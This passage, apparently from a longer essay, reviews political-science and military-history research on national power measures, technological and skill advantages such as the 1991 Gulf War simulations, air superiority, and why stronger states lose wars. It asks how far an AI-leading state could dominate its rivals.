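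Beckley tested the idea on 381 battles since 1900, using a corrected version of a US Army dataset. The outcome was the loss-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. The main predictor was the attacker's share of the two countries' combined income per head, which works like the capability ratio. Richer attackers suffered fewer casualties relative to the defender, and this held after Beckley controlled for troops, tanks, aircraft, artillery, education, religion, democracy and recent coups.

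The regression lets us work out how much better. Its coefficient for income is −1.89, on the logarithm of the loss-exchange ratio. Going from equal incomes to an attacker twice as rich raises the attacker's share from 0.50 to 0.67, and multiplies its relative losses by

e^(−1.89 × 0.167) = 0.73

An attacker twice as rich as the defender would lose about 27 per cent fewer soldiers for each enemy casualty than an equally rich one. An attacker ten times as rich would lose about 54 per cent fewer, with a margin of error from roughly 26 to 71 per cent. This advantage is real but surprisingly small for such a large gap in wealth. Being ten times as rich makes each soldier a little more than twice as effective, which is worth about as much as doubling the army under Lanchester's linear law, or making it 50 per cent larger under the square law.

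The controls may hide some of the benefit, since a rich country can buy more tanks and is less likely to have coups. In a simpler regression that includes only income per head and military spending per soldier, a ten-to-one advantage in both would make each soldier a little less than twice as effective, so the basic result does not depend on the other controls.

This finding has several weaknesses. The full regression covers only 223 of the battles. It accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in losses, compared with 42 per cent without income per head, so income adds only four percentage points. The battles are also far from independent, because the same armies fought each other repeatedly in the world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars. Beckley tried to allow for this by giving each pair of enemies its own term in the regression, but that left too little data to find any significant results.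 Energy use per head and steel production per head, which he tried as substitutes for income, stopped being significant once the regression controlled for culture.

In a separate check of whole wars between two states from 1898 to 1987, the richer side again tended to lose fewer soldiers relative to its enemy. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a few much-studied campaigns. But this is still evidence about casualties, and a state can lose a war despite losing fewer soldiers than its enemy, as the United States did in Vietnam.

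### Multiplying size by wealth

Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, later turned this argument into a measure of national power. The starting point is that gross figures such as population and GDP are misleading because they ignore a country's liabilities. A large population produces a great deal, but it also has to be fed, policed and looked after, and only what is left over can go towards power abroad. The measure multiplies GDP by GDP per head:

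power = GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

Britain and India in 1850 show how much the result can depend on the measure. According to Beckley's 2010 article, Britain's GDP was half of India's and its income per head was four times as high. India was twice as strong by GDP alone and eight times as strong by population. Multiplying the two British ratios, 0.5 × 4, makes Britain twice as strong as India. This ranks the two countries correctly, but two to one still seems low for a state that was ruling the other.

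The choice of measure can also determine whether the United States appears to have a large material advantage over China, the other country now leading in AI, or none at all. CINC has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s. The International Monetary Fund's figures for 2025, rounded, give the United States an output of $30 trillion and 340 million people, and China $19 trillion and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head then makes the United States about ten times as powerful as China. But adjusting for China's lower prices raises its output to about $41 trillion, which reduces the American advantage to about 2.2 to one.

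There is no strong reason to give GDP and GDP per person equal weight. Beckley's measure implies that if two countries have the same GDP but one is ten times as rich per person, its army is ten times as powerful. The regressions on battles suggest it is about twice as powerful. Applying that smaller bonus to the 2025 figures gives the United States an advantage over China of about three to one at market exchange rates, and almost none after adjusting for prices. This calculation is rough because it applies a pattern from twentieth-century battles to whole countries today, but it shows that much of the ten-to-one figure comes from multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

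The measure is hard to test against wars because there are not many of them. *The Power of Nations Code* (thirdwave, 2021), an informal re-run of the data on a programmer's website, describes the method. The method converts each measure into the initiator's share of the two sides' total, then uses a regression to test how well that share predicts whether the initiator won. To distinguish two measures, the test needs wars in which they rank the two sides differently. If the measures are strongly correlated, there will be few such wars, and a handful of results can decide which measure looks better.

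The measure would rise sharply with economic growth from AI. If two countries started equal and one multiplied its output by 3.2 with the same population, its score would rise tenfold, because the formula squares output. CINC would barely change until the growth appeared in steel, energy use or military spending. I wouldn't put much trust in either result, because in the data behind both measures, countries grew rich over generations, and their armies and schools changed along with their economies.

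### Forces in hand

The difference between a state's economy and its army matters most in a short war. The political scientist Mark Souva's Material Military Power index, which covers 1865 to 2019, measures the military forces that states had, not the population and industry they could have used to build more. In 1941 such an index would have been a good guide to the first months of the Pacific war, when Japan took Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, but an index of industry would have been a better guide to the next three years.

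This distinction is a problem for the claim that a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive. A country with such a lead would have to win with the forces it already had, plus whatever it could build before its rivals caught up. The size of its economy, which is most of what CINC and GDP measure, would have little time to affect the outcome. But if its rivals survived the first attack, the outcome would depend on production, and the country with the better AI might not have more factories.

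Even with a perfect count of weapons, forecasts of war would have large errors. Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts used the best methods available to predict casualties. Beckley reports that the most accurate forecast of American losses was three times too high, the next six times too high, and most more than ten times too high. These errors favour the view that technology is decisive, because the side with better equipment did far better than predicted.

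### Allies and distance

All of these measures describe one country at a time, but wars often involve coalitions. *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarises work by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, who argue that it is a mistake to measure a coalition's strength by adding up its members' scores. Each member has a reason to let the others do the fighting, so the coalition's strength depends on how much effort its members choose to make. Kenkel and Ramsay built a model of both the bargaining before a war and the fighting itself, and used the outcomes of disputes to estimate that effort.

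A state trying to dominate all its rivals may still beat them when their combined score exceeds its own, if each of them holds back. But the threat of complete domination gives each rival an unusually strong reason to fight, so the state should not count on the usual amount of free riding.

Distance also weakens a country. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, criticises studies of relative power for leaving out the "loss-of-strength gradient", the tendency of a state's power to decline as it fights further from home. The article is about how disputes begin, but the point also applies to who wins them. If a state with a six-to-one advantage could use only a third of its strength across an ocean, its advantage there would fall to two to one. Long-range missiles and cyberattacks weaken less with distance than armies do, so the loss might be smaller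 for a country leading in AI that relied on them.

Beckley argues that states seldom fight when one of them is sure to win, so the weaker side in a war usually has more resolve or some other advantage. Win rates from actual wars will therefore understate the value of resources.

### What to assume at two to one and ten to one

None of this produces a reliable table of win rates for wars, like the one for battles. But a reader needs some number, and a simple formula can at least keep the guesses consistent. Economists who study conflict often assume that the odds of winning depend on the ratio of resources, *r*, raised to some power *m*:

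chance of winning = *r*^*m* / (*r*^*m* + 1)

If *m* is zero, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever its resources. If *m* is one, a side with twice the resources has two-to-one odds of winning. The formula leaves out draws.

| Value of *m* | Chance of winning at 2 to 1 | Chance of winning at 10 to 1 | Advantage needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | about 9,800 to 1 |
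| 0.7 | 62% | 83% | about 710 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 67% | 91% | 99 to 1 |

For wars between states, the middle row is a reasonable assumption. It has the stronger side winning a little over 60 per cent of wars at two to one, and a little over 80 per cent at ten to one. This is a judgement rather than an estimate from a single dataset. The two-to-one figure is close to the result for the campaigns in the previous section, where attackers with between two and four times the defender's troops won 65 per cent of the time. For ten to one, Arreguín-Toft's 70 per cent is probably too low for wars between states, because it includes so many insurgencies. The figure should still be well short of 100 per cent, because far stronger states have sometimes failed. France could not keep its chosen emperor on the throne of Mexico in the 1860s, and the United States failed in Vietnam.

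The bottom row is the better choice if researchers have mostly mismeasured resources. Carroll and Kenkel's findings and the bias in which wars get fought are both good reasons for moving towards it. But even the chances of winning in the bottom row are lower than domination requires. If the wars were independent, a state with ten times the resources of each of four rivals, fighting them one at a time, would beat all four about 68 per cent of the time if *m* were one, and a little under half the time if *m* were 0.7.

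The table's last column is the least certain, because hardly any wars between states have involved advantages of a hundred to one or more. It also assumes that adding more of the same kind of resource keeps raising the odds of winning at the same rate. A weapon that the other side couldn't counter could raise them much faster. A leader whose only advantage was having more soldiers, steel and money than its rivals would need an advantage far greater than ten to one to count on beating them all.

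## Technology and the skill to use it

Countries that start wars with better weapons than their targets usually win them. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, recorded when each state adopted each of 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. They score a state by counting the weapons on the list that it has or has replaced with something better, and treat the side with the higher score as the more advanced. In 103 cases from wars between states, initiators with the more advanced arms won 89 per cent of the time, and initiators with less advanced arms won 50 per cent. (A draw counts as half a win.)

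The better-armed state won nearly nine in ten of the wars it started, but only half of those in which a less advanced state attacked it. The results imply that initiators were the better-armed side in about half of the cases, so the better-armed side won roughly 70 per cent of all the wars. Initiators also won 70 per cent. Knowing who had the better weapons is therefore about as useful for predicting the winner as knowing who attacked, and knowing both is considerably more useful.

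States with better weapons also tend to have more resources, which could explain some of their success. Hariri and Wingender separate the two by adding a term for which side had superior material capabilities, as the Correlates of War project measures them. Their estimates give these chances of winning for the state that started the war:

| What the initiator had more of than its target | Estimated chance of winning |
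|---|---|
| Neither advanced arms nor resources | 43% |
| Resources only | 67% |
| Advanced arms only | 72% |
| Both | 96% |

A state that won 96 per cent of its wars would beat four rivals in a row about 85 per cent of the time, which is much better than a ten-to-one advantage in resources alone seems to offer. But the estimate is imprecise, because it relies on better arms adding 29 percentage points, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from 9 to 49. The estimate also describes wars that the initiator chose to fight. A state that wanted to dominate everybody would have to fight rivals it would otherwise have left alone, and it would probably be less likely to beat them.

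The scores also count a lead of one weapon the same as a lead of ten, so they can't show how the odds rise with the size of the gap. Stephen Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* measures the gap by comparing the average year in which each side's weapons entered service. If one army's tanks and aircraft date on average from 1975 and the other's from 1960, the first has a 15-year lead. Biddle found that such leads were a poor guide to who won. The resource measures that Biddle compared to coin flips did not predict casualty ratios in battles either, although the number of defenders per kilometre of front did seem to affect how much ground attackers gained.

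A gap in years is an imperfect measure of a technological lead, because weapons do not improve at a steady rate. Air forces went from biplanes to jets in the 15 years before 1945, but a rifle from 1960 is still effective today. Few wars have good records of the age of each side's equipment, so researchers could also have missed a real effect. Still, if weapons alone decided wars, the effect of a gap of a decade or more should show up even in rough data.

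Biddle sorts theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment, meaning the doctrine, tactics and skill with which an army uses what it has. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle thinks none of the three has solid empirical support, and that predictions based on force employment have a poor record too. In his own theory, Biddle tries to make force employment precise enough to test.

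### How armies survive modern weapons

By 1914 machine guns and artillery could kill almost anyone who crossed open ground in a crowd. Later weapons have mostly increased the distance from which an army can kill soldiers it sees. An army therefore has to keep its soldiers from being seen and hit while still moving them to where they can take or hold ground.

By 1918 armies had worked out a solution, which Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out and move in small groups from one piece of cover to the next. While one group moves, others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down, which soldiers call suppression. Attackers also use combined arms, meaning that infantry, tanks and artillery work together, because each can deal with threats that would stop the others. Infantry can clear a wood of antitank rocket teams that a tank crew would never see, and a tank can destroy the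 machine gun that is holding up the infantry.

Defenders disperse and hide in the same ways. They also hold positions many kilometres deep and keep some forces in reserve, so an attacker who breaks the front line meets another line behind it, and then fresh troops. A commander who attacks such a defence has to gather forces at a few points and accept being weak everywhere else.

Better weapons help less against an army that stays hidden, because a gunner can only hit what he can find. Suppose an attacker replaces guns accurate to 1,000 metres with guns accurate to 3,000. If the enemy has parked its tanks on open ground, the attacker can fire at them for two extra kilometres of the advance. If the enemy keeps its tanks below ground level until the attacker is 1,000 metres away, the fight begins at about the same distance as before.

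New technology should therefore widen the gap between armies that can use the modern system and armies that can't, but have much less effect on fights between two armies that can. The theory also implies that a large army that exposes itself may lose its soldiers before it can use them.

This matters because not every army can learn the modern system, even though none of its techniques sounds difficult. Chenoweth, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conventional and Interstate Warfare* that it requires thousands of junior officers to make their own decisions and scattered units to coordinate while moving. Superiors have to trust people they can't watch. Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, points out that an autocrat may not want junior officers to have that much freedom.

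Biddle tests the theory on three operations in which numbers or technology ought to explain the result. In March 1918 German troops broke through the British front in France after more than three years of stalemate, using much the same weapons as before. In July 1944 three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen after an enormous air bombardment, and a deep German defence stopped them. The third operation is the Gulf War. Owens thinks the theory does better than its rivals in all three, but seriously objects to it as an account of wars. Germany probably had the more skilful army in both world wars, but Allied material superiority and its own bad strategic choices led to its defeat in both, in the first case eight months after the March 1918 breakthrough.

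### The Gulf War of 1991

The Gulf War is the main modern example of a technologically superior force crushing a large army. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) reports that the Coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them. That loss rate, fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940.

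The fighting on the ground was just as lopsided. The American VII Corps, which attacked Iraq's best divisions, destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers. It lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, a ratio of about 70 to one. In the Battle of 73 Easting, an American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Over the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American, and the Americans destroyed another of their own vehicles by mistake.

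The technological gap, which Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years, varied a lot between weapons. The American M1 tank and the Soviet-designed T-72 went into production within ten years of each other. The later M1A1 had thermal sights, which detect heat and work in darkness and blowing sand, and a gun that could destroy a tank with its first shot at 3,000 metres. In the sandstorm at 73 Easting, the sights let American crews see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis. A tank advancing at 20 kilometres an hour takes nearly five minutes to cover that distance, and one American tank made the first three kills of the battle in under ten seconds. The Coalition could also suppress Iraq's air defences almost completely and fly freely.

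The US Marines, however, mostly drove M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, which were older than the T-72 and had no thermal sights. They lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though some of the Iraqi armoured divisions they attacked fought back. Biddle treats this as strong evidence that better tanks can't explain the result. It is weaker evidence that aircraft can't explain it, because the Coalition had bombed the divisions near the border, where the Marines attacked, harder than it had bombed the elite Republican Guard further back.

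Bombing does not fully explain the result either. The air campaign destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks in the area, but around 2,000 remained. By Biddle's lowest estimate, 600 of these fought back, which is more tanks than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. At 73 Easting, Iraqi soldiers stayed at their weapons as American tanks drove past, and later counterattacked in the dark. The Coalition was also sometimes outnumbered, as at 73 Easting, where its force was smaller than the Iraqi brigade it destroyed.

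The Iraqis were incompetent, but that alone probably doesn't explain the Coalition's low loss rate. The Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982 were also much worse soldiers than their opponents, yet by Biddle's figures the attackers in both cases had a loss rate at least ten times as high as the Coalition's.

The US Army has also held hundreds of practice battles in California between visiting M1A1 units and a resident force that plays an enemy equipped with T-72s. The resident force almost always wins, which shows that good crews in supposedly worse tanks can beat the M1A1. But these results exaggerate how much skill matters, because the resident force fights on the same ground all year, unlike the visitors.

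### Technology multiplied by mistakes

Biddle concludes that the Coalition's technology and the Iraqis' mistakes together produced the extreme result. The Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground and hiding the soil, as Western crews do. The piles made the tanks easy to see on a flat desert and did not stop American shells, which sometimes went through the sand, through the vehicle and out the other side. The Guard also laid almost no mines and hardly used its artillery.

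Iraqi forward observation posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming, and Coalition bombing made this mistake worse. After weeks of air attacks, Iraqi crews had learned to leave their vehicles, which were the usual targets, and run to shelters when they heard explosions. When the American tanks opened fire, many crews seem to have mistaken it for another air raid. American aircraft therefore helped to win the battle, even though they had not destroyed many of the tanks in it.

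An unusually detailed record of 73 Easting let researchers test this explanation on a computer. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, and the US Army reconstructed the battle almost vehicle by vehicle and then fought it again with changes. Biddle reports these results for the attacking force, which had 68 armoured vehicles:

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
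|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

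When the simulated Iraqis made both mistakes, they lost 86 vehicles, or 43 for each American vehicle lost. When they made neither, they lost about 30, or 0.6 for each American vehicle lost. Correcting the two mistakes changed the ratio of losses by a factor of about 70, although neither side's weapons changed.

Defenders had less room for mistakes when the attacker had better technology. When the Americans had thermal sights, correcting only one of the Iraqis' two mistakes barely helped. The Americans could still destroy the whole force if the tanks were visible or the crews were surprised. When the researchers took away the sights, Iraqis who had been warned could leave their tanks behind piles of sand and still destroy 39 American vehicles.

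The attackers also needed skill. In another run, the researchers kept all the American technology and both Iraqi mistakes, but let the American formation string out during its approach, as a badly trained unit might. American losses rose from 2 to more than 25, because the tanks arrived in small groups that could not destroy enough of the defenders before coming into view.

These results give the weaker side less reason for optimism than they may seem to. Biddle (1997) explains in his *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulation gives both sides American standards of performance except where the researchers add a mistake. An Iraqi force with "neither" mistake therefore has American skill and Iraqi equipment, and very few armies are that skilled. According to the simulation, even an army with American skill in everything except posting sentries would have lost almost everything.

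### Was technology enough by itself?

Several analysts disagreed with Biddle. Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought what mattered most was the Coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were. The Dupuy Institute describes a wider split between "technocrats", who thought that stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics had made Iraq's combat experience irrelevant, and "humanists", who thought that training and leadership mattered more.

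The political scientist Daryl Press argued that technology and skill were each enough to win without the other. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with relatively simple equipment fought off a large Iraqi attack without loss, so skill seems to have been enough there. At Wadi al-Batin, American tanks won easily even though they fought at short range, where the Iraqis should have been able to hurt them. Press thought the tanks' armour made them nearly invulnerable.

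Biddle replies that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, and that defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses. Attacking a prepared position is much harder. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between 4 and 11 hits at point-blank range, so the battle is weak evidence of what a skilled defender could have done. The Iraqis did destroy four M1A1s there by hitting the thinner armour on their sides or rear. This fits Defense Media Network's report that T-72s hit seven M1A1s without damaging them. The tank was very hard to destroy from the front, so a skilled enemy would have tried to hit it from the side or rear.

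Biddle seems to have the better of the argument about these two battles, but he and Press are answering different questions. Press wants to explain why the Coalition won so easily, and Biddle wants to explain why its losses were at least ten times lower than those of earlier successful attackers. Biddle himself says that the Coalition's victory surprised nobody. His simulations show that a skilled Iraqi army would have inflicted heavy losses on the Coalition, but not that it would have kept Kuwait.

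Whether an advantage is decisive depends more on whether the stronger side wins than on how heavy its losses are. But those losses can still determine whether it keeps fighting. Chenoweth and colleagues report that most states in wars since 1816 lost less than 10 per cent of their armed forces, and that the median state lost 4.5 per cent. Wars nearly always end because someone decides to stop. A leading state that lost two thirds of its vehicles in every major assault might still defeat one rival, but it would have little left to fight the next.

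### Control of the air

Technological advantage has its best statistical record in air power. Richard Saunders and Mark Souva, in *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020), worked out which side, if either, controlled the air in the decisive battle of conventional wars between 1932 and 2003. Controlling the air made a country significantly more likely to win both the battle and the war. It predicted the winner of the war better than use of the modern system, type of government or a general measure of military power did.

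This challenges Biddle's argument to some extent. Soldiers can hide from aircraft, but an army that can never safely move by day has trouble bringing up reserves, which the modern system depends on. Aircraft also have less to hide behind than soldiers do, so better sensors and missiles should give a larger advantage in the air than on land.

But a country has to win air superiority during the war. A state that controls the air in the decisive battle has usually beaten the other air force already, which takes pilots, planning and numbers as well as good aircraft. The finding shows that control of the air is valuable, but not how reliably a state with better aircraft will get it.

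Russia did not gain control of the air in Ukraine, despite having a much larger and more modern air force. American intelligence expected Russia to destroy Ukraine's air defences and open the way for its ground troops. *The failures of Russian Aerospace Forces in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2024) attributes the failure to Russian doctrine, poor Russian intelligence, and Ukrainian resolve and inventiveness. According to Defense News' *Success denied*, Ukraine followed a strategy of air denial. It kept enough air defences working to make flying over its territory dangerous, without trying to control the sky itself. This kept Russian pilots from finding and attacking Ukrainian forces as they moved.

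Russia might have changed this within a month or two if it had been better at learning how to avoid missiles. Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 went very differently, with Israeli aircraft flying over Tehran within days. *The Enduring Primacy of Air Superiority in Modern Warfare* (Deptula, 2026) treats the campaign as the latest proof that control of the air is essential to victory. Deptula, a retired American general who helped plan the air campaign of 1991, is an advocate for air power, but the contrast between the two wars is real. Both fit Biddle's theory fairly well. Ukraine moved many of its missile launchers just before the invasion and kept moving them, while Israel found and destroyed much of what Iran had. Even so, Iran's government survived the war.

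### Which armies can fight this way

If skill matters this much, a leader choosing whom to fight would want to know in advance which armies are skilled. One danger with Biddle's theory is that we might call an army skilled because it won. To avoid this, researchers have to classify how an army fought separately from the outcome of the battle.

Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the modern system quantitatively in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012) and found that armies which used more of it than their opponents were more likely to win. Together with Saunders and Souva's results, this indicates that the modern system is a cause of victory but probably not the strongest one, at least in wars where aircraft could reach the battlefield.

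In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long looked for the sources of skill by asking why democracies tend to do well in war. They concluded that most of the advantage comes from better-educated people, good relations between soldiers and politicians, and a Western cultural background. Some of this advantage is probably the effect of wealth that Beckley found, since rich countries have more schools and fewer coups.

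The political scientist Jason Lyall looked inside armies instead. Lyall's Project Mars covers 250 conventional wars since 1800, including many outside Europe that the usual lists omit. The main measure is a coefficient of military inequality, based on how a state treats the ethnic groups from which it recruits:

inequality = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *t*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the army, and *t*ᵢ is 0 if the state treats the group as full members of the community, 0.5 if it discriminates against them and 1 if it has used violence against them. If 60 per cent of an army comes from a group treated as full members, 30 per cent from one that faces discrimination and 10 per cent from one that has suffered state violence, the army's score is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.25.

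Lyall found that armies with higher scores lost more soldiers for each enemy they killed. More of their soldiers deserted or changed sides, and their commanders more often placed units behind the front to shoot those who ran away. Desertion could ruin the modern system. A soldier hiding alone in a ditch is well protected from artillery, but he can also leave easily. Officers who expect their soldiers to desert keep them close together, where better weapons can kill more of them.

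As with all of these studies, the pattern might have other causes, since states that persecute their own people may also be poor or badly governed. But Lyall's finding is useful because an outsider can observe the inequality before a war, without guessing how well an army will fight. It also suggests that some weaknesses are hard to fix quickly. Iraq could have taught its crews to dig better holes in a few weeks, but a state that has repressed people for decades can't make them loyal in that time.

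### How much a lead adds

The simulations of 73 Easting give the clearest comparison between skilled and unskilled opponents. Against Iraqis who made both mistakes, thermal sights and control of the air reduced American losses from 40 vehicles to 2, a factor of 20. Against Iraqis who made neither mistake, the Americans lost almost 50 of their 68 vehicles even with both technologies. They couldn't have lost more than 68 without them, so the technologies reduced their losses by at most a factor of about 1.4. The technologies might also have increased the number of Iraqi vehicles the Americans destroyed, but nobody tested that.

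A reasonable working assumption is that a lead like the one in 1991 makes a force at least ten times as effective against an army that exposes itself, and less than twice as effective against one that does not. This judgement is based largely on one battle in a desert, where an army that makes mistakes has no cover. The first figure would probably be lower in forests and cities.

In the division-level battles, attackers won about 55 per cent of the time when numbers were even and 71 per cent when they outnumbered the defender two to one. Under Lanchester's linear law, a lead against a competent defender is worth at most that increase in numbers, while a tenfold advantage would put the attacker in the range where attackers won every time. Under the square law, both gains would be smaller, and the tenfold advantage would be worth only about three to one in numbers.

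So a technological lead can make victory almost certain, but in the past this has also depended on the opponent. The United States and China are each other's most likely opponents in a contest over AI, and neither can assume that the other would fight like the Iraqi army. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders know little about how well its army would perform.

Those who expect AI to be decisive can reply that the skill an army needs rises with its opponent's technology. In the simulations, an army that made one serious mistake could hold its own against an attacker without thermal sights, but was helpless against one with them. Defending against a larger lead than the one in 1991 might take more skill than any human army could have, especially if AI also gave the leader's forces better tactics and fewer mistakes of their own. Digging a tank into the ground protects it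 from a thermal sight two kilometres away, but would do little against thousands of cheap drones that could each fly over and look into the hole.

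## Wars that the stronger side lost

In the nineteenth century, much stronger states beat much weaker opponents more than four times in five, but since 1950 they have lost about as often as they have won. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft published both findings in an article (Arreguín-Toft 2001, *How the Weak Win Wars*) and extended them to 200 conflicts in a 2005 book of the same title. Some of the losing states won nearly every large battle they fought, so anyone who expects a leader in AI to dominate the world needs to explain these defeats.

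### What counts as stronger

Arreguín-Toft measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. The stronger side's total is then halved, because great powers have commitments elsewhere. A war goes on the list if the result is still at least five times the weaker side's total:

(population × armed forces of the stronger side) / 2 ≥ 5 × (population × armed forces of the weaker side)

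Before the halving, the stronger side therefore needs an advantage of ten to one. The measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, so a state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent qualifies (3.2 × 3.2 is about ten). This threshold is lower than a tenfold advantage in resources, though many wars on the list were much more unequal than this example.

The measure also leaves out wealth and weapons, so it is a poor guide to technological gaps. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had about three and a half times as many people and four and a half times as many active troops. Multiplying those ratios and halving the result gives a score of nearly eight to one. The United States has almost four times as many people as Iran and about twice as many active troops. It scores only four to one, too low for the list, although it spends roughly a hundred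 times as much on its armed forces as Iran does.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side's win rate | Wars with opposing strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% | 22% |

(The last column, which matters for one of the explanations below, comes from the 2001 article and covers slightly fewer wars.)

The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of the time over the whole period. The fall from 88 to 49 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the last group has only 43 wars, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent.

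Arreguín-Toft's coding of the outcomes is open to more serious objections. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so his list exaggerates how often weak states won. That is reasonable for judging domination, since a state that fights to a draw has not dominated its opponent. Many civil and colonial wars also left no record of the forces or strategies involved. Colonial wars made up much of the nineteenth-century total, so part of the trend may come from a change in who was fighting whom.

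Which side won can also depend on when the outcome is judged. The book's total of 200 wars includes the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that began in 2001 and 2003, and its percentages add up only if both are counted as American victories. According to the publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft (2005), the United States won in Afghanistan "in a few months". The Americans drove the Taliban from power in 2001, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

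*Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, by Enterline and Magagnoli, found a similar trend in a separate count of 66 campaigns by foreign powers against insurgents. The foreign power achieved military success in 72 per cent of the campaigns before 1946 and 48 per cent of those after. The paper argues against the idea that such wars are hopeless.

### Unequal stakes and mismatched strategies

Andrew Mack offered the first general explanation in 1975, in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. As Arreguín-Toft summarises it, the stronger side has less reason to keep fighting because its survival isn't at risk, while the weaker side's may be. As the war drags on, voters or rival politicians in the stronger state force its leaders to give up, even if its army is undefeated. Mack's main example was Vietnam.

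Arreguín-Toft objects that if a large gap in power always produced a large gap in resolve, wars with similar gaps in power should end the same way in every period, and they don't. Stronger states also sometimes convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa from 1899 partly because it thought the safety of India depended on the sea route around the Cape. These are good objections to the idea that power alone determines resolve, but they are less effective against the idea that resolve matters. Nationalism could have given weaker sides more to fight for in 1960 than in 1860.

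Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war. The stronger side's is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, meaning systematic attacks on civilians and other violations of the laws of war. If both sides choose the same approach, the stronger one can use its full strength and should win quickly. If they choose opposite approaches, much of that strength is wasted, the war drags on, and the weaker side should win.

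The test partly supports this. Stronger sides won 76 per cent of wars in which both sides used the same approach and 37 per cent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars of the second kind also lasted longer, at 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. Arreguín-Toft found the same pattern when the weaker side received no outside help, so such help does not explain the difference.

But mismatched strategies were too rare to account for most of the defeats. By the article's percentages, only about 22 of 170 wars had mismatched strategies, and the stronger side lost roughly 14 of those. It also lost about 36 of the other 148, which the theory predicts it should have won. Strategy also can't explain much of the decline in the stronger side's win rate. If the win rates for each kind of war had stayed constant, the growing share of mismatched wars would have lowered the overall rate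 by about 7 percentage points, from about 74 to 67 per cent. It actually fell by 39 points.

Arreguín-Toft's definition of barbarism is also a problem. He codes a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker kept killing civilians after its own assessments had cast doubt on whether the bombing worked. A campaign that quickly succeeded could never qualify, so the finding that such bombing tends to fail follows partly from the definition.

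### Aims and information

Patricia Sullivan's 2007 explanation starts with the stronger side's aims. A state can achieve some aims by force alone, such as destroying an army or seizing a city. Other aims require the enemy to change its behaviour, and the enemy decides how much punishment it will accept before doing so. The stronger state may know its own military strength well and still badly underestimate how much punishment the enemy will accept.

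Sullivan tested this on 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, the model got 80 per cent of the outcomes right. Its estimated chance of success was 7 per cent for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and 93 per cent for the United States in the Gulf War of 1991. Whether 80 per cent is impressive depends on how often the great powers succeeded overall.

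A later study by Sullivan and Michael Koch compared the results of 126 such wars with their original political aims. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports that great powers almost always succeeded when they wanted to overthrow a government or defend an ally from an immediate threat, but succeeded less than a third of the time when they wanted to impose a policy. This difference is far larger than the one between matched and mismatched strategies. Part of it may arise because states use force on the hardest political problems only after everything else has failed, but the pattern fits the individual wars well.

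Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) blame these defeats on the way modern armies move and supply themselves. A nineteenth-century army on foot bought or took its food locally, so its soldiers constantly dealt with local people and learned who they were. A mechanized army brings its own fuel and food and passes through villages in armoured vehicles. It knows less about the population, so it punishes the wrong people and creates new enemies.

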